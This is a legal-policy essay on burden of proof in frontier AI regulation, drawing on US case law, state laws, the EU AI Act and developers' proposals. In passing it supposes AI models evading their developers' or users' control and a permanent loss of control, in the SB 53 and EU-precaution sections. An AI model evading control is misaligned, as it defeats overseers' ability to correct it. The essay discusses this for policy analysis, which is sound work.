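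### Lawsuits and other people's admissions

Suppose first that no such rule exists, and that a hospital sues B because criminals used B's model in an attack. The hospital's lawyers want to use Amodei's essays as evidence that such models are dangerous. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is not hearsay if it is used against an opposing party that made it, adopted it or authorised someone to make it. The rule also covers statements by the party's employees about matters within their jobs. Amodei has no such connection to B, so the rule could allow his essays as evidence against Anthropic but not against B.

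If Meta were the defendant, its own reports on Muse Spark would be more useful to the hospital than anything Amodei wrote. The hospital might also cite the open letter that Meta's chief scientist signed, arguing that AI risk is part of his job. But the letter asked for tools to pace AI development and did not call Meta's models dangerous.

Amodei's essays might still be admissible for a narrower purpose, such as showing that B had heard of the alleged danger. Anthropic's researchers could also testify in person about their experiments, and B's lawyers could question them.

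A judgment against one firm does not normally bind another either. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), a man sued for government records about a vintage aeroplane after his close associate had already sued for them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected "virtual representation", the theory that a person can be bound by a case he took no part in because someone with similar interests fought it. *Opinion Recap*, by Kalaskar, reports that the Court sent the case back for lower courts to determine whether the second man was acting as the first man's agent. B is A's competitor, not its agent, so a verdict that A's model was dangerous would leave B free to argue the point again.

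### Hearings for each firm

A rule for the whole industry wouldn't come from a lawsuit like the hospital's, though. If Congress passed the rule as a statute, B might complain that it never got a hearing and that Congress had listened mostly to B's competitors.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Colorado officials had ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and a company that owned real estate there objected that it had had no chance to be heard. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes assumed that this was true and still ruled against the company. When a rule applies to more than a few people, he wrote, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in it. Legislatures pass general laws that hurt individuals, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing them first.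 What protects those individuals is their power, "immediate or remote", over the people who make the rules. (This is less reassuring for a Chinese developer, whose employees mostly cannot vote in American elections.)

Holmes distinguished an earlier case in which a local board had to decide whether to charge for paving a street, whom to charge, and how much. That decision affected relatively few people, each on individual grounds, and they had a right to a hearing.

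A threshold that applies to any model with a certain ability raises the same general question for every company that trains one, even though few companies train the most capable models. B would therefore probably lose its complaint about the statute. But a decision that B's safety case is inadequate would concern B alone, so B would probably have a good claim to a hearing when a regulator applied the statute.

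### Presumptions against a whole industry

B might next argue that Congress cannot presume B's models are dangerous and make B prove otherwise. Twenty-two coal mine operators made a similar argument in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), when they challenged a federal law that made them compensate miners disabled by black lung disease (pneumoconiosis). If a miner with the disease had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that his mining work had caused it unless the operator produced evidence that it had not.

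The Supreme Court upheld the presumption, holding that Congress needed only "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". The operators also bore the burden of proof in their challenge to the law, because they had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally.

Part of that case resembles the disagreement among AI developers. The law prevented officials from rejecting a miner's claim solely because an X-ray showed no disease. The operators said the medical consensus was against Congress and good X-rays reliably showed whether a miner was ill. But Congress had also heard of a study in which post-mortem examinations found the disease in about a quarter of some 200 miners whose X-rays had looked clear. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress was entitled to resolve the doubt in the miners' favour, and the Court declined to reopen the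 medical debate.

Once it was proved that B's model can carry out a long network attack, the law would presume that the model could contribute to a catastrophe unless B showed that it could not. Test results and research on how such an attack might spread would probably be enough to connect the proven fact to the presumed one. Even if B showed that most specialists thought the danger small, it would probably lose as long as Congress had credible evidence to the contrary. Warnings from B's rivals would help show that Congress had acted rationally, but Congress could have reached the same conclusion without them.

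B could try to distinguish the coal case. Congress had reports that 100,000 active and retired miners already had black lung, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The presumption was also weaker than the rule B faces. It required an operator to produce evidence, but the operator would not lose if the evidence was evenly balanced, whereas B would. Still, makers of new drugs have carried this heavier burden for decades, so B would find it hard to argue that the Constitution forbids it.

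A better argument for B may be that publishing weights is a form of speech. The Court treated the black lung law as purely economic regulation, and courts usually examine restrictions on speech more strictly. If a court accepted B's argument, a rational connection alone might not be enough.

Arguing that the rule favours its larger rivals would probably not help B much. The coal operators objected that new companies had an unfair advantage because they owed nothing to former miners. Marshall replied that how to divide the costs was up to Congress.

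The Court was more careful about liability for past conduct. Marshall was reluctant to justify such liability as deterrence or punishment, because the operators might not have known of the danger when they employed the miners. He accepted it as a way to make those who had profited from the miners' work share its costs. If Congress made B pay for damage done by weights B had already published, rivals' earlier warnings would make it harder for B to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

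### What an agency has to find first

B would have a better chance if Congress had instead passed a general law on AI safety and an agency had written the rule. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace rule because the agency had not made the finding its statute required.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. There was good evidence that benzene was dangerous at higher levels, but not at ten parts or below. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected, and the three seemed never to have been exposed to more than nine parts. But the researchers did not consider this proof, because the three had probably been exposed to other possible carcinogens elsewhere. OSHA relied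 instead on a general policy of assuming that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and setting the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had no power to create what was in effect its own burden-shifting rule. The agency had to show that long-term exposure to ten parts per million of benzene was at least more likely than not to present a significant risk. He noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a substance was safe, but not in this statute.

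Only two other justices joined the part of Stevens's opinion on the burden of proof. A third, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove a safe level, but four justices dissented, so no majority endorsed the exact wording of the test. The idea of significant risk remained in use. When the Court heard a challenge to OSHA's cotton dust standard the following year, the secretary of labor described his duty as eliminating significant risks as far as was feasible, and the Court upheld the standard.

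B would compare its own models to benzene at ten parts per million, because its rivals' warnings are mostly about the most capable models and B's are weaker. The agency would be repeating OSHA's mistake if it had tested only the rivals' models and assumed that B's were dangerous too. It would avoid that mistake if it had tested models like B's and found that they could carry out long attacks.

The agency would also have to decide how large a risk must be to count as significant. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's lower estimate was a 2% chance by 2100 of AI killing more than 10% of humanity. For the average person, that is a more than 0.2%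 chance of being killed, over twice the risk in Stevens's petrol example. But the forecast is about AI in general, and the agency would need evidence about the models its rule covers.

Stevens's phrase "more likely than not" also raises a problem that he did not have to resolve in his case. If the agency gave the warners' 10% estimate a 1% chance of being right and otherwise expected no risk, the overall risk would be one in a thousand, as in the earlier example. That sounds significant, but B would reply that, by the agency's own figures, there is a 99% chance that the risk is zero. A legislator could prevent this argument by telling the agency to multiply the size of a possible disaster by its probability.

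Stevens did not require scientific certainty. OSHA could interpret its data using cautious assumptions, even at the risk of overprotecting workers, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. Published research by the firms that concede the danger could be part of that body. A chief executive's estimate of the odds of catastrophe would be weaker support unless he explained its basis. An agency regulating AI would also need some data before it could use cautious assumptions to interpret it.

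He also suggested that OSHA could collect more evidence by requiring monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the permitted limit, then lower the limit if the results showed it was too high. An AI agency could similarly require developers just below its threshold to test their models and report the results. This would burden B much less than a ban on release, and the agency would learn whether its threshold was set correctly.

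Powell added that the agency must find that its rule would significantly reduce the hazard. This requirement could be the basis of B's best argument. If developers abroad continued to publish equally capable models, B could argue that keeping its own off the internet would reduce the hazard very little.

### When the statute is unclear

Suppose the AI safety law tells the agency only to "ensure that advanced AI is reasonably safe", and the agency reads this as permission to demand proof from developers. Until 2024, courts often had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even when they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

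This weakens the agency's position. A judge would look for the best reading of "ensure", and B could cite Stevens for the view that an agency normally has to establish the need for its own rule. The judge may consider the agency's interpretation, particularly if it depends on facts within the agency's expertise, but does not have to follow it. Rivals' warnings would not help here, because they are evidence about AI and the judge is deciding what Congress authorised.

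After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy, so a judge should not lightly overrule the agency's conclusion that a particular model can break into networks. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. For example, it could require developers to show that their models stay within a risk limit and let the agency set that limit. A court would then make sure that the agency stayed within those terms and reasoned properly.

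Congress would still need to give the agency some guidance. Stevens worried that the government's reading of the benzene statute would give OSHA almost unlimited power over industry, and that such a "sweeping delegation of legislative power" might be unconstitutional. A law that required an agency to make AI developers prove safety, without defining "safe", could face the same objection.

### Minority opinion and hypothetical risk abroad

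International trade law has dealt more directly with disagreement among experts. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeals body considered a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The treaty governing such bans required governments to base them on an assessment of the risk. The appeals body said that a government did not have to follow the majority of scientists, and could act in good faith on a dissenting opinion held by qualified and respected sources.

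Europe lost anyway. Its studies covered the general dangers of the hormones but not the residues left in meat when farmers used the hormones to promote growth. One expert estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating such meat, but the appeals body did not think this was enough, because he had not based the figure on his own studies of those residues.

B could not bring a WTO case, since only governments can, and the treaty was about food safety and animal and plant health. The reasoning still fits B's challenge well. A government could side with Hinton and Bengio even if most researchers disagreed with them, but besides their estimates, it would need some assessment of the danger from models like B's.

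The European Union's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) was more favourable to the regulator in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, because its use might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics used to treat people. The court upheld the ban, even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. It said that regulators may act before scientists have fully proved a risk if the available data adequately support it, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also said that regulators may depart from their advisers' conclusions if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

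The result of this test for B would probably depend on the danger. Criminals can use a capable model to attack a network, and AISI and CAISI have measured that ability, so B could hardly call the danger hypothetical. The case for regulating loss of control is weaker, because there is little evidence about how B's agents behave and a permanent loss of control is still mostly a forecast. A European regulator would be in a stronger legal position if it wrote separate rules for the two dangers, so that B could not use the weaker case to overturn both.

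### What has to go into the record

The record is the evidence on which an agency bases its rule. The table lists findings an agency might need to defend against B. Congress could legislate with fewer of them.

| Finding | What rivals' concessions add | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Some models have dangerous abilities | Test results and incident reports that outsiders can check | Tests by government or independent laboratories |
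| B's model has them | A reason to test it | The tests themselves |
| The abilities could lead to a catastrophe | A possible mechanism, such as Amodei's botnet | Studies of whether the mechanism would work |
| The rule would reduce the danger | Evidence of what safeguards cost and how well they work | Evidence that they work on open weights, and that users would not simply switch to another firm's model |
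| B knew of the alleged danger | Public warnings | B's own documents and testimony |

An advocate relying on executives' warnings is most likely to neglect the second row. Even a hundred signatures from conceding firms would be almost no evidence of what B's model can do, which a week of testing might settle. If B refused to hand the model over before release, the agency would have to get the evidence some other way, unless the statute counted a refusal against B. An advocate drafting the statute should therefore ask for a power to demand access as well as a burden of proof.

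The rivals' statements are also more likely to change than the rest of the evidence. BP eventually abandoned its call for action on climate change, and a new chief executive at Anthropic or OpenAI could decide that the danger had been exaggerated. B would then ask the agency to repeal the rule. If the agency had relied mainly on the old warnings, it would have trouble explaining why the retraction should count for less than they did, whereas if it had relied on tests of B's models, it could ask B for better tests.

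## How current AI laws treat firms that disagree

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of them exempts a developer for believing that its models are harmless. But the three states mostly require developers to publish their own risk assessments, so a firm that sees no danger can publish that conclusion and continue its work. The EU comes closer to putting the burden of proof on developers, because a developer there must prove that its model doesn't warrant the strictest duties in order to avoid them, but it doesn't need approval before releasing a model.

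### Computing power and revenue as triggers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two states largely copied it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer, which has further duties, is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Engineers and accountants can check these thresholds, which don't depend on the chief executive's views about catastrophic risk.

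SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A firm must plan for such incidents even if it dismisses the risk of human extinction.

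In its findings, the California legislature mentioned a concern that advanced AI systems could have dangerous capabilities, but it did not cite any executive's warning. It also observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Meta was among the developers that had adopted one. The legislature therefore relied more on leading firms' practices than on their statements, and it made a common practice mandatory.

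New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to use California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's law. For example, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the law's administrative costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement resembles a licence but isn't a safety check.

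Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill uses the same triggers and, from 2028, adds a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party.

### How a sceptical firm could comply

In all three states, the developer writes its own framework. SB 53 requires the developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set those thresholds.

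Suppose Firm B, the hypothetical developer that thinks no firm's models could cause a catastrophe, has $600 million in revenue and trained its latest model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 therefore applies to it in full. B publishes a three-page framework under which it considers a model dangerous at hacking only if the model shuts down a simulated national power grid unaided. B runs the simulation once, the model fails, and B reports that the risk is low. It promises to add safeguards if a model passes the test, and writes that it sees no need for outside testers now. SB 53 requires B to describe its approach to using outside testers, but apparently doesn't require it to use any.

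B has probably complied with SB 53, which doesn't let California reject B's threshold as too high or stop the release. B may face less legal risk than a more careful rival, because the state can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and B's framework commits it to less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it.

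B could also use an exception in the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. Zuckerberg's remark that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades could become a legal argument under this exception. The argument would be stronger for a model that repeats a textbook recipe than for one that works out why someone's experiment failed.

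SB 53 bars developers such as B from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere but unreasonable statement can therefore still break the law. If AISI had just published a test in which B's model completed a long network attack, B would struggle to argue that it was reasonable to report that the model lacked this ability. The state's attorney general would have to prove the violation, but independent tests would make this much easier.

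B's own staff could also expose a sham assessment. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is the only burden of proof that SB 53 expressly places on developers, and it concerns their treatment of employees rather than the safety of their models.

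### What an auditor could do about it

Illinois requires an "independent audit of compliance" with SB 315's safety framework requirements, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must know about frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor also gets access to all the materials needed for the audit.

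If she audited B, she could check whether B ran its power-grid test and whether the person in charge had the authority to delay a release. She could also compare B's published summary with the full results. She would probably find any worrying result that B had hidden. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), her report would have to explain each way B had departed from the law, and B would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

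Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the auditor mainly checks whether B followed its own written policies. She could find B fully compliant even if she thought its model was dangerous, because SB 315 does not set a maximum level of risk. The recommendations she must make are about B's policies and processes for complying.

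She could press B harder in two ways. First, she could argue that a test no current model could pass is not an assessment, so B has not complied. Second, she could cite the requirement that the framework describe how B incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most other large developers test for long network attacks, she could ask why B does not. B would answer that its own disagreement means there is no consensus. A recognised national standard for these tests would remove that defence.

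State officials may not be able to see the redacted text either. DLA Piper found no provision that expressly gives Illinois a right to see the unredacted report, though B must keep a copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

### The presumption in EU law

The EU's AI Act deals with disagreement more directly. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has capabilities that make it a model with "systemic risk". The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold.

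Under Article 52, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it rejects the argument and the extra duties apply. B therefore bears the burden of proof, because it loses if the matter stays unsettled. B's main argument, a general disbelief in AI catastrophe, does not qualify because it is not a characteristic of B's model. B would have to show something like a lack of dangerous abilities.

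B could still put its model on the market if it lost that argument. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can later require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but it must justify doing so.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to proceed only if the remaining risks meet them. They choose the criteria themselves, as in California, but must explain them to the Commission's AI Office.

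Meta refused to sign any of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that the rest, particularly the copyright rules, was bad for innovation. Because xAI's choice shows that a company can reject most of the code for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, Meta's refusal is weak evidence of what it thinks about safety.

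Refusing to sign the code does not remove a company's duties. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's guidance suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Meta could submit its April framework, but it might then have to explain why safeguards that fail under attack on 60% of dangerous biology questions are adequate. xAI has to make a similar case for transparency and copyright.

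| Law | Trigger | Where the firm's own view matters | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | It sets its own risk thresholds | Disclose, and follow its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | Disclose in more detail, and file a statement before operating |
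| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The same as California | The same | Disclose and, from 2028, pass an audit against its own framework |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | It proposes its own measures, which the Commission can reject | Show that it complies, and prove its case if it wants an exemption |

### Proposals from the developers

Several developers want laws that go further. The proposals differ most in who decides whether a model is safe and what happens if nobody can tell.

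Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that proved too dangerous.
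- Independent experts would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do.
- A much more powerful model could not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. A regulator would set the levels.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If legislators already accept that the danger exists, this is a good reason to bind every firm, including those that dissent, but it gives them no reason to believe in the danger in the first place.

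Amodei's second and fifth principles seem to put the burden of proof in different places. If the regulator can ban only a model that proves too dangerous, a model with inconclusive test results can go on sale. But if a developer needs adequate safeguards to pass a certain level, it presumably has to wait when nobody can tell whether its safeguards are adequate. Amodei calls his text an early outline, so legislators would have to decide where the burden falls.

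According to UA.News, OpenAI's plan for capability thresholds does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity, the plan's proposed measure of ability, in different ways. If each firm could choose its own method, a dissenting firm could choose one that kept its model below the threshold.

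Google has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and government would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would certify their own compliance to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model. Google presents this as an alternative to giving government discretion to block releases. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its stated process. A sceptical firm could satisfy this about as easily as the Illinois law.

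Microsoft went furthest, in a 2023 document that predates the current dispute. It proposed that a new regulator license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres used to train them. Licence applicants normally have to show that they qualify, so this would probably be a true shift in the burden of proof.

An agency needs evidence about each firm's models, and Meta's plan to give the government partly trained models would provide it months before release. But Pielemeier and colleagues point out that Zuckerberg rejects review before release and does not mention outside audits in his August essay. Officials who found something alarming would have to persuade Meta to act or find another law to use. The plan could still be a useful part of a burden-shifting rule if legislators also gave officials the power to act on what they found.

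California may produce the next law. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies, in order N-9-26, to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful systems, but the order itself created no new duties. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, Anthropic proposed in October that independent assessors check developers' safety claims and publish the results. If the assessors confirmed a risk of catastrophic damage, the attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model's deployment, internal use or further development. Anthropic concedes the danger, but its proposal would still require the state to prove its case before stopping a model.

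OpenAI proposed that developers build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. B could build an excellent one and never use it, because B would never believe a threat had arisen. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, suggests that independent overseers examine a developer's failure to act as well as its actions. OpenAI also wants independent technical assessments when serious risks appear, separate from an annual audit of legal compliance. That separation makes sense, because the annual audit would not establish whether the model was safe.

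| Proposal | Who judges whether a model is safe | Likely result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's fifth principle | Probably a regulator | The developer waits |
| Anthropic, to California | Independent assessors, then a court | The model stays in use |
| OpenAI, to California | Independent assessors, and the developer itself | The model stays in use |
| Google | The developer, with audits of its process | The developer can release |
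| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing body | The developer does not get a licence |
| Meta | The developer, after sharing partly trained models | The developer can release |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would have nothing to prove, because no evidence could get a superintelligent system approved. A much milder bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper.

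The chances of a federal AI law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says they could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

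### The joint body that the companies dropped

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were considering regulating themselves through common standards and outside evaluation, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 정 (2026) in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*. One idea was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers and is funded by them. Experts at the new body would evaluate high-risk models.

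The companies dropped the plan. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by 金融界's *英伟达、Meta等AI巨头质疑Anthropic“过度警告* (2026), Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk worried that the plan would give the leading AI companies even more power. The same report describes executives, including Huang, asking Amodei at the White House why he had spoken so publicly about cyberattacks and extreme unemployment. Amodei replied that the industry should be honest with the public about what its models can do.

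The three objectors held different views of the danger. Musk had broadly supported Amodei's call to slow down, and Huang and Zuckerberg had not. A developer can therefore concede the danger and still refuse to be regulated by its competitors. When the firms that conceded the danger tried to set up a body to regulate the industry, other large companies objected, which also weakens any claim that those firms consented to regulation on the industry's behalf.

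The objection was reasonable, because a body funded by its largest members could have written tests that favored their own models, leaving smaller rivals little recourse. But the objection is to who would run the body, so it applies less to a public agency that answers to elected officials, and much less to a published test that every firm can run.

### Whether leaders are writing rules to burden rivals

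David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself, according to UA.News. In September 2026, when he co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, Sacks again raised the possibility of regulatory capture, this time by large AI companies in general.

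There is good evidence that these companies are trying to influence the rules. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much, according to 정. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to change the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

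In Illinois, lawmakers amended SB 315 partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says the changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also gave developers until 2028 to publish a framework and arrange an audit, although the law takes effect in 2027. These changes suggest that Anthropic wanted a more manageable law for itself. But because delay and confidentiality are as useful to Meta as to Anthropic, they are little evidence of whether Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals.

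According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because real pressure on regulators usually builds slowly and in private, whereas companies and the public are debating AI regulation openly. He has a point about the essays, but lobbyists also negotiate the wording of bills, which few members of the public read.

A duty that depends on how capable a firm's models are applies to the leading firms first and to their rivals some months later. This slows the leaders, but it may also benefit them, because the first company to submit a safety case could set the pattern for everyone else's.

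One way legislators could reduce the advantage to large companies is a size threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue used in all three state laws. This protects start-ups but does not help Meta, and it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that it might need another law for smaller developers. Among companies above the threshold, the burden would still be heavier for the smaller ones. A $5 million audit would take 1% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earns $50 billion.

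Pooled funding could narrow that gap. Anthropic proposed that California pay assessors from a state-run pooled fund, so that they would not depend on the companies they examine. If contributions rose with revenue, the largest companies would pay the most. New York and Illinois already divide their administrative costs among large developers, but each developer in Illinois hires its own auditor.

Anthropic has also proposed assigning assessors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. A company then could not choose a lenient assessor, and a leading firm could not get a friendly one assigned to a rival. But few people can assess frontier models, and some of them have probably worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. A random draw could still give Meta an assessor who used to work for its competitor, so the rules would need to let firms object to particular assessors.

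None of these answers settles who decides what counts as safe, and a law could most easily favour closed models through that decision. SB 53 requires developers to describe their security practices only for "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model does not break the rule. But a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covered, unless legislators made an exception. This is because a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, as OpenAI acknowledged in its letter to California.

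### Foreign developers of downloadable models

The text of the American laws seems to cover a developer in China that posts its weights online. California and New York define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits an open-weight release. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's and Illinois's do not specify how much in-state activity is enough, according to DLA Piper. Alibaba and Tencent are far above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, which includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

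California's SB 53 is less strict with smaller frontier developers. One with $400 million in revenue must publish a basic report on each new model, but it is exempt from the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

Collecting a penalty is harder than imposing one. If California won $1 million from a Chinese company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States, it would probably need a Chinese court's help to collect the money. A state has more power over businesses in its territory, such as cloud companies that run the model for customers and websites that host its weights. OpenAI suggested dividing the duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls. Under that division, California could order an American cloud company to stop running a dangerous model even if the developer didn't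 respond to the state.

SB 53 currently counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used enough computing power to pass the threshold. An American firm that downloads a large Chinese model, retrains it slightly and sells the result therefore seems to have no obligations under the law.

The EU has more leverage over foreign developers. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants European business customers has reason to comply. DeepSeek's December policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and covers the same four dangers as the code's safety chapter. The prospect of selling in Europe is a plausible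 explanation, though the overlap may be a coincidence.

Export controls affect Chinese developers by restricting their supplies. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to end remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. The Business Times reports that OpenAI also supports the three export bills he endorsed. These measures would make it harder to train a powerful model, but they would apply to a Chinese developer no matter how good its safety case was. An exception like the Montreal Protocol's could let a foreign developer rent computing power abroad if it submitted its models for testing. Amodei would probably object, since he wants the controls to preserve an American lead as well as to slow dangerous work.

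All these methods become much less effective once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. A rule therefore has to influence the developer before release. If the developer has no foreign sales or suppliers to lose, only its own government can influence it. China's draft export controls might cover some of the same models, if officials adopt the controls and apply them to published weights.
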